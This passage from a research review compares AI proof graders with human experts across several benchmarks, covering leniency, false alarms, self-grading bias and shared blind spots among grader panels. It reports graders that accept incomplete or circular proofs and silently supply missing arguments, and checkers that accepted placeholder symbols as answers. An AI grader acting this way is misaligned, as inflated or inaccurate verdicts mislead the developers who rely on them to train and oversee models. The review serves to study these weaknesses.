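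OPC-R1-8B is R1-Qwen3-8B further trained on the corpus's human labels. This training raised its agreement with the human judges by 13 points for a single verdict and 17 for a majority vote. The model may have learned which omissions these judges accept, as well as how to find errors. It scored lower on proofs from other sources, but still higher than R1-Qwen3-8B did on them.

### Graders that give points

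Competitions usually award points for partial progress, and several AI graders do the same. ProofAutoGrader, from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that includes a reference solution and marking guidelines. It gives each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The average marks it gave 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones. The correlation on the harder problems fell to 0.87 when the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, repeated the comparison with 170 of their internal systems.

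The 14 models wrote 840 solutions in total. A confusion matrix, which counts each combination of expert and AI marks, shows where the marks on individual solutions differed. The experts and the AI grader most often disagreed about whether a solution was incorrect or partly correct. The researchers also found that ProofAutoGrader tends to give too many points, and they describe two of its mistakes in detail.

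In the first, a solution starts from the given condition 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. It then uses the standard fact that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt, and concludes that eight times that fourth root is at least xyzt. This step is invalid because it replaces the larger side of the inequality with something smaller. For example, the numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1 satisfy the condition, since 28 ≥ 20, but the conclusion would require 16.9 ≥ 20. ProofAutoGrader repeated the step without objecting to it, while the expert gave the solution 0.

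The second mistake is about severity. A geometry solution relies on a lemma that is false as stated because it omits a condition. The lemma is easy to prove once the condition is added, and the rest of the solution is complete, so the expert gave 6 points out of 7. ProofAutoGrader also identified the lemma as false, but gave the solution 0.

The same researchers built IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with expert marks. They asked models to put each solution into one of four categories, from incorrect to correct, without a reference solution or guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the expert's category for 44.3% of the solutions and o3 for 54.0%. Guessing would get about 25%, since the categories are about equally common. ProofAutoGrader also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its correlations were high. The researchers attribute this difference partly to the averaging and partly to the extra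 information that ProofAutoGrader receives.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much that information helps. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs by three models, which five experts marked from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts used it as a guide while giving credit for other valid approaches. The researchers then had o3 mark the proofs with different materials:

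| What o3 had besides the problem and proof | Within one point of experts | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.5% | 1.68 |
| Reference solution | 65.3% | 1.33 |
| Marking scheme | 72.8% | 1.07 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.96 |
| Both, median of five runs | 77.7% | 0.93 |

The last row shows the ProofGrader system. Without the extra materials, o3 overscored the weakest proofs by an average of 1.7 points. It had no way to measure how far a failed attempt had got towards a full solution.

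More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and those experts were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader was within a point of the experts about ten percentage points less often. The real gap may be larger, because ProofGrader was compared with marks the experts had agreed on after discussion, while the 87.5% is based on their marks before discussion. ProofGrader also had the experts' marking schemes. When o3 used a different scheme for the same problem, its marks were further from the experts', so a scheme helps partly by giving the grader the experts' way of dividing up the points.

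*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 90 solutions to problems shortlisted for the IMO and 385 solutions to problems from two 2025 olympiads. When the model marked a solution in a single call without a reference, its mark was within one point of the human mark for 50% of the first set and 32% of the second. Giving every solution the most common mark would have achieved 31% and 56%, so the model did much worse than this baseline on the second set.

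RefGrader grades a proof in five stages. It sorts known solutions into groups, finds the group closest to the proof, breaks that group's approach into its main steps, divides seven points among those steps, and then marks the proof. The best versions came within one point for 69% of the first set and 67% of the second. With a reference solution but no points scheme, the figures were 51% and 29%.

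### Marking undergraduate work

Human graders don't always agree on points either. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) used 65 answers to first-year exercises at Imperial College London. Three students who had taken the course wrote the answers and included some deliberate mistakes. Two people independently marked each answer from 0 to 5. Their marks were the same for 32.3% of the answers and within one point for 72.3%, and the correlation between them was 0.49.

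The AI system wrote feedback on each answer, and a second model turned the feedback into a mark without seeing the answer. Gohr and colleagues tried five models in the second role. With the best system, built on GPT-4.1, the correlation with the human marks was between 0.57 and 0.64. That looks better than the human graders, but the comparison was with final marks that one of the researchers had settled after reviewing every disagreement. If two sets of marks have correlation r and equal spread, a third marker of the same quality should have a correlation of

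r ÷ √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

with their average. For r = 0.49 this is 0.57. So if the settled marks behave roughly like an average, GPT-4.1 did about as well as another human marker would have, or slightly better. The researchers had used 32 of the 65 answers while developing their prompts, which may have helped it a little.

In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), teaching assistants agreed with each other much more often than with an AI grader. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a grader built on o3-mini assessed 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem from an American undergraduate course. Each chose one description from a rubric for the quality of every answer. The two assistants chose the same description 86.7% of the time, while the AI grader matched the graduate assistant 67.3% of the time and the undergraduate assistant 62.7%. On the last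 part of the problem, the assistants agreed on 93% of the answers, but the AI grader matched each of them on only 33%.

When the assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The AI grader often found the same mistakes as the assistants but treated them as more serious, and it required steps that the course allowed students to skip. A shared rubric doesn't remove this kind of disagreement if graders must decide for themselves which errors are "major" or "minor".

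### Pass or fail on olympiad proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested newer models on IMO-GradingBench with an easier task. The models had the reference solution, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, four of the five models matched the experts' pass-or-fail verdicts 84% to 87.5% of the time, with kappas of about 0.65 to 0.72. A grader that failed every proof would have matched 71.5% of the time. gpt-oss-120B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much to run as Claude Opus 4.7, had the highest agreement, but the differences among the four are too small to rank them.

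Grayzel also ran three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs and combined their verdicts in different ways. The published scores imply these error rates:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Agreement | Missed errors | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts | 87.3% | 10% | 19% | 85.8% |
| At least two of three accept | 86.3% | 16% | 9% | 87.5% |
| All three accept | 87.9% | 7% | 22% | 85.4% |

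Requiring all three to accept gives the highest raw agreement, and a simple majority gives the highest balanced accuracy. The rules differ mainly in which mistakes they produce. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding flawed proofs would require unanimity, even though that rejects more than a fifth of the good ones.

Naik and colleagues asked six models to judge proofs without a reference solution, as a grader would have to on a new problem. Two of the models were from leading labs (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and four were smaller open ones. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. On the two sets graded with points, a proof counted as correct only if it had full marks. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was missing errors. On average, their rate of missed errors was 13.3 percentage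 points higher than the two larger models', while the two groups' false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 percentage points.

### Repeated runs and different prompts

The smaller models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues had each model grade each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts matched. For Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench, they matched 76.8% of the time. Because there are only two possible verdicts, two of the three still match when the third differs, so one of the three possible pairs agrees. On average, then, two runs agree on 76.8% + 23.2% ÷ 3, or 84.5%, of proofs. The human judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed with one another more often than that, though on different proofs.

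The choice of prompt mattered even more. Naik and colleagues compared a prompt with few instructions, one with a points rubric, and one that demanded a strict check of every step. The strict prompt lowered balanced accuracy most for GPT-5.2, by 27.3 points. It also brought missed errors close to zero for most models, so GPT-5.2 probably caught at least as many errors as before. If it did, its acceptance rate for correct proofs must have fallen by at least 54.6 points, twice the drop in balanced accuracy.

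Naik and colleagues suggest that checking step by step may make a model overlook how the rest of a proof resolves an apparent problem. False alarms could also add up over many steps, as in the example of a grader that flags 2% of valid steps. Either way, a model can look like a good or poor judge depending on how it checks proofs, even though its mathematical ability is the same.

They also used prompts to improve the smaller models. An AI coding agent searched for prompts that work well together, using gpt-oss-120B as the grader and 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. The resulting system makes 12 model calls per proof. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and seven use specialized prompts, such as one that checks whether every theorem's conditions hold. The system accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it, so a proof needs acceptances from both kinds of call.

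On ProofBench, this vote raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its three verdicts then matched 92% of the time. Asking the single best prompt 12 times helped less, probably because repeated calls tend to make the same mistakes. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt made little difference. Even with the vote, gpt-oss-120B missed errors in 14% of the flawed proofs on IMO-GradingBench, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2, which had more false alarms.

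### Why some researchers trust these graders and others don't

Dekoninck and colleagues call the best graders human-level, while an earlier study by Petrov and colleagues found AI judges poor at marking olympiad proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues offer several reasons for the conflict, including the older models and the harder task of giving points. The studies with a human comparison fit the second reason fairly well:

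| Study | What is compared | Two people | AI grader and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% | 89.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | Within one point out of 7 | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | Same rubric description | 86.7% | 63–67% |
| Gohr and colleagues | Correlation of marks out of 5 | 0.49 | 0.57–0.64 |

RefGrader gives the best evidence on the effect of the grading scale because it holds everything else fixed. The single-call grader that did worse than giving every proof the same mark was still good at separating complete solutions from the rest. Most of its mistakes were in how much credit it gave incomplete attempts, and those mistakes disappear when every incomplete attempt fails. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that confirming a complete proof is easier than judging how close an incomplete one is to being complete.

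This also helps explain why reference solutions seem to matter much more in some studies than in others. They reduced o3's average error in points on ProofBench, but made no significant difference to verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus, where GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3 from 83.1% to 85.9%. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution allowed cheap models to catch up with expensive ones on pass-or-fail verdicts, but the corpus results give some reason to doubt that. Grayzel also ran the cheap models at their strongest reasoning settings and counted 6 points as a pass, and either choice could have narrowed the gap.

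A simpler scale does not guarantee agreement. On the same 292 proofs, with the same yes-or-no question, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were 28 points apart, so results from older models could easily lead to a pessimistic conclusion. The strict prompt had about as large an effect. Instructions mattered less when the grader had a detailed marking scheme. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3's average error was 0.96 points when it could give credit for other approaches and 1.10 when it had to follow the scheme literally.

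Yes-or-no verdicts also carry less information than points. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used different graders to pick the best proof for each problem. The proofs picked by ProofGrader, which gives points, averaged 4.14 out of 7, while those picked by a grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. Picking the proofs that experts marked highest would have averaged 4.62. A developer choosing among imperfect proofs may therefore prefer the grader that gives points, even though it agrees with experts less often.

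The effect of mathematical level is harder to assess. Human graders agreed least on the first-year exercises, which were much easier than olympiad problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. The lack of a detailed rubric for each exercise probably matters more. There is less evidence about advanced university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) examines the gap between AI and human evaluation of university-level proofs. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, used three experienced university graders to mark its 11 graduate-level proof problems because its designers did not think an AI judge could be relied on alone. The AI judge in that study was GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models that did well on olympiad proofs.

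## Finding where graders and experts differ systematically

Two graders can agree with experts equally often but make opposite errors. One might accept many flawed proofs, which would teach a model in training that the flaws are acceptable, while the other might reject sound proofs because they skip routine steps. Researchers who examined individual disagreements have found both tendencies. So far, AI graders have mostly missed errors in proofs by other models and flagged nonexistent errors in proofs by students, though the evidence about students is thinner.

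### Claims that a solution only partly proves

Pandit and colleagues looked at how Seed-OSS-36B judged several of the solutions in Hard2Verify. It repeatedly accepted claims that were only partly proved.

In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single input, then treated them as equal everywhere. The annotators objected that the coefficients "need not match". For example, x² and 2x both equal 4 at x = 2 but have different coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the unsupported generalisation.

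The other example comes from the first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for which real numbers α the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers. To see what a proof has to cover, write α = m + β, where m is an integer and β is at least 0 and less than 1:

1. For n = 2, the sum is 3m + ⌊2β⌋, which must be even. Either m is even and β is below 1/2, or m is odd and β is at least 1/2.
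2. For n = 3, the sum is 6m + ⌊2β⌋ + ⌊3β⌋, which must be a multiple of 3. This leaves β below 1/3 if m is even, and β at least 2/3 if m is odd.

An α that is not an even integer could fall into either of these branches, so a proof has to rule out both. Claude Sonnet 4's proof considered only the branch where m is odd. The missing branch includes 0.1, which isn't a solution because the sum for n = 10 is 1. So the final answer is still right, but the proof is incomplete. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step too.

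Models often make the first kind of mistake when they write proofs. Human judges working with Dekoninck and colleagues found that models tend to generalise from simple cases. In one geometry proof, Grok 3 Mini checked the claim on an equilateral triangle and a few triangles with specific coordinates, and attributed the remaining numerical discrepancies to rounding.

Two examples can't show how often a grader overlooks such errors, but the results for all 1,860 steps point in the same direction. The scores that Pandit and colleagues published imply these rates:

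| Grader | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 63% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90% | 2% |

The weaker graders rarely rejected valid steps because they accepted almost everything. Pandit and colleagues note that the graders' ranking roughly matches how well they solve hard problems, and suggest that a model may need some ability to solve problems before it can check solutions.

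### Repeating or repairing a flawed argument

Naik and colleagues studied flawed proofs that graders had accepted and found two common patterns. In the first, the grader restates the flawed reasoning and approves it. For example, gpt-oss-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities without examining it closely. In the second, the grader supplies a missing argument itself. When another proof left out part of a case analysis, gpt-oss-120B invented the justification and accepted the proof.

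The second pattern, supplying unstated reasons, is not always a fault. Expert readers do it too, as the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study seemed to, and a reader who never did would reject most published proofs. It becomes a problem when a grader fills a substantial gap without identifying it, and so in effect judges a better proof than the one it received.

One of the study's prompts uses this habit by asking the grader to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed repairs. Another has the grader test every stated lemma on small examples. With a set of 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found the error at least once in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone. This suggests that the model misses many errors it is able to find.

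However, Naik and colleagues checked by hand only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's descriptions of the errors. The prompts also raised false alarms on up to 37% of correct proofs. A developer who ran all 12 prompts would usually get the right objection in at least one response, but would still need to work out which objections to believe.

### University-level proofs in QEDBENCH

*QEDBENCH*, from February 2026, compares AI graders with human experts on advanced undergraduate and early graduate proofs. Its 272 problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams in ten subjects, and the researchers reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, spent over 1,000 hours grading proofs in their own fields.

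The experts gave each proof one of six scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means the reasoning is correct but overlooks a minor case or explains a point too briefly, while 0.75 means the proof has a small but real error. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9. Seven models then graded the same proofs using the same rubrics.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, passed 90.2%. The published figures for three of the graders imply the following results for every 1,000 proofs:

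| Grader | Proofs passed | Missed errors | False alarms | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 677 | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 | 74% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the most similar to the experts', largely because its false alarms cancel out many of its missed errors. *QEDBENCH* describes it as the closest to the experts based on this pass rate, but GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with them more often, despite passing more proofs than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.2 Pro still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed.

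The benchmark's best-known figures are the largest score inflation in any one subject: 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Across all subjects, the seven graders' average scores were 0.035 to 0.106 above the experts' average of 0.795. The 0.30 and 0.36 figures come from combinatorics, which may have had as few as 11 problems, since its reported pass rates are all multiples of one-eleventh.

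In complex analysis, the graders were sometimes harsher than the experts. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower on average. The researchers suggest that experts accept unstated steps in standard calculations, while the graders deduct points for them.

The range of the scale could also explain part of this contrast. Most proofs in complex analysis were good, so a grader that made random mistakes would have little room to score them too high. Many proofs in combinatorics were poor, which left plenty of room to score them too high. Random mistakes alone would then make the grader look harsh in complex analysis and lenient in combinatorics.

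### Errors that the QEDBENCH graders overlooked

One algebra problem is about maps that preserve addition and multiplication on the numbers a + b√5, where a and b are rational. One solution needed to show that such a map leaves every rational number unchanged, but its proof assumed this fact, so the expert gave it 0.5. All seven graders missed the circularity, and several gave the proof full marks.

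The claim is true and has a short proof. The map must send 1 to 1, so it must send every whole number to itself, and therefore every fraction. Graders that can produce this proof may have filled it in without detecting that the solution omitted it, as in the second pattern Naik and colleagues describe.

In another case, a solution relied on a false upper limit, d(d − 1)^(L − 1), for the number of connected sets in a network where every point has d neighbours. The formula counts routes that never double back, but connected sets can also branch, so there can be far more of them. The expert identified this limit as the main step of the proof. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave the solution 0.75 and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5, and all three criticised the proof only for being unfinished.

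The most extreme example is a solution that contains no argument. It restates the theorem, gives a plan to prove the two directions separately, and breaks off mid-word. Human graders gave fragments like this 0, but five of the AI graders gave this one between 0.5 and 0.75.

Models that check final answers can make similar mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one of those studies, researchers submitted single symbols or generic opening phrases in place of answers. Llama-3-70B accepted about 81% of them on average, and GPT-4o about 15%.

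Some examples in *QEDBENCH* are more debatable. One problem asks for a proof that any cut in a graph is a union of minimal cuts that don't overlap. A cut is the set of edges between two parts of the graph. GPT-5 Pro assumed the graph was finite. An expert gave its proof 0.25 because the theorem also holds for infinite graphs, while nearly all the AI graders gave it full marks. The problem is in the algorithms category, and people who study algorithms usually take graphs to be finite, so another expert might have agreed with the AI graders.

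### How far the design explains the leniency

*QEDBENCH* required its graders to return only a score. Some of them can reason privately before they answer, but models such as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 don't, so they had to score a long proof immediately. Extended reasoning improved most graders on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, so these models might have caught more errors here if the prompt had let them work through each proof first.

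The researchers used a second prompt to ask each grader to explain the score it had already given, so the explanations may not reflect how the grader arrived at that score. The researchers conclude from these explanations that graders reward the look of a proof over its substance. The scores for unfinished proofs are better evidence for that conclusion.

The published prompt also has places for the rubric and the solution, but not for the problem. Unless the rubric or the solution restated the problem, a grader could not check whether the solution had added an assumption. This could explain some of the missed errors, including the one about infinite graphs.

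The rubrics are a smaller concern. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted them and Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and both models were also graders. The researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured GPT-5.2 Pro, which agreed with the experts most. But the experts then revised the rubrics until they matched their own grading, which should have made it easier for every grader to agree with the experts. The rubrics are therefore unlikely to have caused so many missed errors.

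A larger gap is that *QEDBENCH* does not report how well two experts agree. The pass mark falls between a small error and a minor oversight, and experts could easily disagree about which of these a proof contains. If an expert gives a proof 0.75 and a grader gives it 0.9, that counts as a missed error. Some of GPT-5.2 Pro's missed errors may be borderline proofs that a second expert would also have passed.

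### False alarms on students' proofs

In the undergraduate course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, the AI grader was stricter than the teaching assistants. How often it gave the same solution-quality mark as they did varied greatly across the five parts of the problem:

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistant and AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% |
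| C | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| All parts | 86.7% | 67.3% |

Part E accounts for about three-fifths of the overall gap. On part D, the AI grader agreed with the graduate assistants almost as often as the undergraduate assistants did. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how the grader treated 30 answers to one question.

The AI grader objected when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, and it sometimes penalised students for taking a very different approach from the instructor's. Its prompt included the rubric and the instructor's solution, but a course's conventions about what students can leave out are often unwritten. Some of the false alarms about skipped steps may therefore be due to missing information, and adding a list of permitted omissions to the prompt might prevent them.

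The later parts of the problem also build on the earlier ones, so a grader has to decide how much to penalise an answer that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Researchers face the same difficulty when they label steps after the first error. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that the assistants used their discretion here, while the AI grader applied the rubric more rigidly.

The same thoroughness was more welcome in written feedback. Thirteen other assistants compared the AI grader's comments with human ones without knowing who had written them. They often found the AI's detailed comments useful for answers with major errors. For correct answers, they thought it said too much, and one objected that the steps were already "pretty clear".

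A poster from Bentley University reports much stronger disagreement. Carter, Friedman and Tavakoli, in *Can AI Grade Mathematical Proofs?*, compared Gemini with professors on 233 proofs by undergraduates:

| Outcome | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Neither found a mistake | 4 |
| Both found the same mistake | 6 |
| Each found a different mistake | 150 |
| Only Gemini found a mistake | 73 |
| Only the professor found a mistake | 0 |

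In the poster's data, people and AI agreed on whether a proof had a mistake for 160 of the 233 proofs, or 69%. The poster's headline says they disagreed about 96% of the time, but that figure includes the 150 proofs in which they reported different mistakes. A beginner's proof can easily contain several mistakes, so both could have been right.

Even that figure makes Gemini look better than it is, because Gemini found fault with 229 of the 233 proofs. It caught every flawed proof, but it also rejected 73 of the 77 that the professors accepted, and its kappa with them is only about 0.07.

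Carter and colleagues also looked at why Gemini had objected to those 73 proofs. They attributed 35 of the disagreements to a mistake by Gemini and 2 to a mistake by the professor. In the other 36, neither was clearly wrong. On such proofs, Gemini typically made pedantic comments or criticized students for early slips they had later corrected. Across all the proofs, grammar and syntax were among its most common complaints.

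This is weaker evidence than the teaching-assistant study. The project was still recruiting experts to complete the comparison, and the task was to give feedback, which may have made Gemini more likely to find something to criticise. Still, both studies found that graders object to things teachers are willing to overlook.

### Whether the author's identity matters

These studies could mean that AI graders are too lenient with models and too strict with students. A plausible reason is that models tend to write proofs that look complete and confident, while students leave things out. But none of these studies gave the same grader both kinds of proof with the same instructions. The studies of students also used different prompts and easier mathematics, and their human graders were teachers who knew what to expect from students at that level.

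*GTBench* offers a more controlled comparison, though only between models. GPT-4o and three experts judged proofs by five models on the same 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory. Some of the results were:

| Author of the proofs | Average length in words | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 243 | 82% | 81% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 856 | 27% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,976 | 36% | 21% |
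| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, told to reason step by step | 7,611 | 0% | 18% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the experts with Gemini's ordinary proofs and harsher with its very long ones. The experts also had trouble finding the main argument in the long proofs. With 11 problems, GPT-4o's drop from 36% to 0% is a difference of only four proofs, so this is only a hint that length can reverse the direction of disagreement.

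GPT-4o also disagreed with the experts about what kind of error a proof contained. On a problem about even cycles, two experts thought that four of the models had invented or misstated a theorem, while GPT-4o labeled the error as a wrong choice of method. On another problem, the experts mostly thought the method was suitable but applied incorrectly, while GPT-4o mostly classified the argument as unfinished. A developer who used GPT-4o's labels to decide what to fix could work on the wrong weakness.

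The experts in *GTBench* also sometimes disagreed with one another. On the ordinary proofs, the average kappa was 0.68 between two experts and 0.50 between an expert and GPT-4o. On the step-by-step proofs, the averages were 0.61 and 0.57, so GPT-4o agreed with the experts almost as much as they agreed with one another.

### The effects of difficulty, prompts and the choice of grader

Errors by stronger models seem harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The grader also rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Harder work can therefore increase both missed errors and false alarms, and the mathematical level alone does not determine which is more common.

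The prompt can considerably change the balance between missed errors and false alarms, as the strict prompt tested by Naik and colleagues did. *QEDBENCH* tested a narrower change, a second rubric that penalises advanced theorems used without proof, as an undergraduate course might. With this rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro's missed errors fell from 38% to 34%, and its false alarms rose from about 9% to 11%. Llama 4 Maverick still missed 72% of errors, down from 75%.

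The researchers conclude that graders largely ignore such instructions. Part of their evidence is that GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts did not improve but fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts had used only the first rubric, so a grader that followed the second rubric should agree with them less. The small change in the graders' error rates is better evidence, though a rule about advanced theorems can only affect proofs that use such theorems.

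Different models also err in different directions when given the same proofs and prompt, as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 did. Gupta and Joshi find that models used as checkers generally lean towards accepting. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39% of correct ones.

The evidence is strongest for the model and the prompt, because researchers have varied each while keeping the proofs the same. It is only suggestive for the difference between student and model authors. An experiment could test that difference by rewriting students' proofs in a model's style, or the reverse, without changing the mathematics.

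### Models grading their own solutions

Developers often have a model check its own work, so it matters whether a model is a worse judge of its own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge one another's proofs as well as their own. The table shows how often each agreed with the human judges, with the figures for the other three authors averaged:

| Grader | Own proofs | Other models' proofs |
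|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

Three of the four graders did worse on their own proofs. Differences in how hard each author's proofs are to judge don't fully explain this, because Gemini, o4-mini and o3 were each the least accurate of the four graders on their own proofs. The individual results have margins of error of three to five points, so the differences for o4-mini and Qwen could be due to chance, but those for Gemini and o3 are larger.

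Dekoninck and colleagues take this to mean that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. This is plausible, because a model that made an error once may well repeat it when checking. But the percentages combine missed errors with false alarms, so they don't directly show that the models were too lenient when grading their own work.

Pandit and colleagues separate the two kinds of mistake, rejecting valid steps and missing errors, and their results are more mixed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept a valid step if it came from their own solution. Gemini accepted 93% of the valid steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also missed more errors in its own solutions than in the other models'.

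GPT-5, however, missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own. This suggests that Gemini's errors were hard for any grader to detect, and that Gemini missed them only partly because they were its own. All three graders, including Claude Sonnet 4, caught Claude's errors most easily. A model that makes obvious mistakes may therefore catch its own errors fairly easily.

The two studies may reflect the same tendency. A grader that readily accepts its own steps will agree with experts more often on valid steps and less often on wrong ones, so its overall agreement will depend on how many of the steps are valid. The studies also used different proofs, and only o3's and Gemini's results in the Open Proof Corpus show a clear disadvantage.

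Pandit and colleagues also compared how well three models solve problems with how well they check their own solutions. For each problem, they calculated the share of a model's steps that were valid and the share on which the model's verdict matched the annotators'. The second share was usually higher, which they interpret as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a grader that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the valid steps, so its two shares are equal. A model's second share will therefore be higher if it checks even slightly better than a grader that accepts everything.

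### Errors that graders share

Graders tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a vote among them can correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

A common formula shows how shared errors have this effect. If the errors of n graders have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the panel is worth about

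n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For nine graders to be worth two votes, ρ would have to be about 0.44. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.3 votes. The average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found among ten judges would make them worth about 3.5.

A panel of graders can miss many more errors when its members share blind spots than when their mistakes are independent. Suppose nine graders each miss 30% of errors, and a proof fails if at least five of them reject it. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses about 10% of errors. Now suppose every grader misses the same fifth of the errors, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each grader still misses 30% overall, but the panel misses slightly over 20%. A larger panel would still miss at least a fifth of the errors.

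*QEDBENCH* recommends combining several graders because a model's apparent ability depends so much on which grader assesses it. A panel would dilute the influence of an unusually lenient grader such as Llama 4 Maverick, but it would help less with errors that every grader misses. None of the seven graders, each from a different model family, noticed the circular argument in the algebra proof.

Varying the instructions may help more than adding graders. In tests by Naik and colleagues, the same model reached different verdicts on 51% of the problems under two of the prompts. With one, it had to demand a justification for every claim, and with the other, it had to look for counterexamples to the lemmas. Prompts that differ this much can expose different errors, but they also produce more false alarms, so someone still has to decide which objections are sound.

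## Repeating the comparison outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, a reader often can't tell whether a step is valid from the reasoning alone. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which step 5 cites a test result for AFP, a protein that doctors measure to identify some tumours, but the case description contains no such result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on the AFP result, and the reasoning still reaches the right diagnosis. All three steps might be sound for another patient, so a grader has to compare them with the case to find the error.

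When an AI agent searches the web or handles a customer's request, each step is an action. Whether that action was right depends on what the agent's tools returned and which rules it had to follow. Some mistakes, such as deleting a file, can't be undone.

There may also be more than one good next step. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of diagnosis from medical images, physicians rated the importance of diagnostic steps. They gave the same rating 75.2% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.36, and most disagreements were about whether a step was essential or optional. They agreed on the preferred order of two steps 74.1% of the time. A reference solution is less useful in such cases because it shows one acceptable route when there may be several.

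### Labelling the actions of AI agents

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had five models attempt 200 tasks that require tools such as web search. This produced 1,000 trajectories, or records of everything the agent did, with 8,509 steps. Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

- A correct step is accurate and clearly advances the task.
- A neutral step is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
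- A wrong step contains a factual error, breaks a rule, or repeats a failed action without a real change of approach.

Later steps that depend on a wrong step also count as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. This rule combines the two that Yang and colleagues used in mathematics, Error Propagation and Error Cessation.

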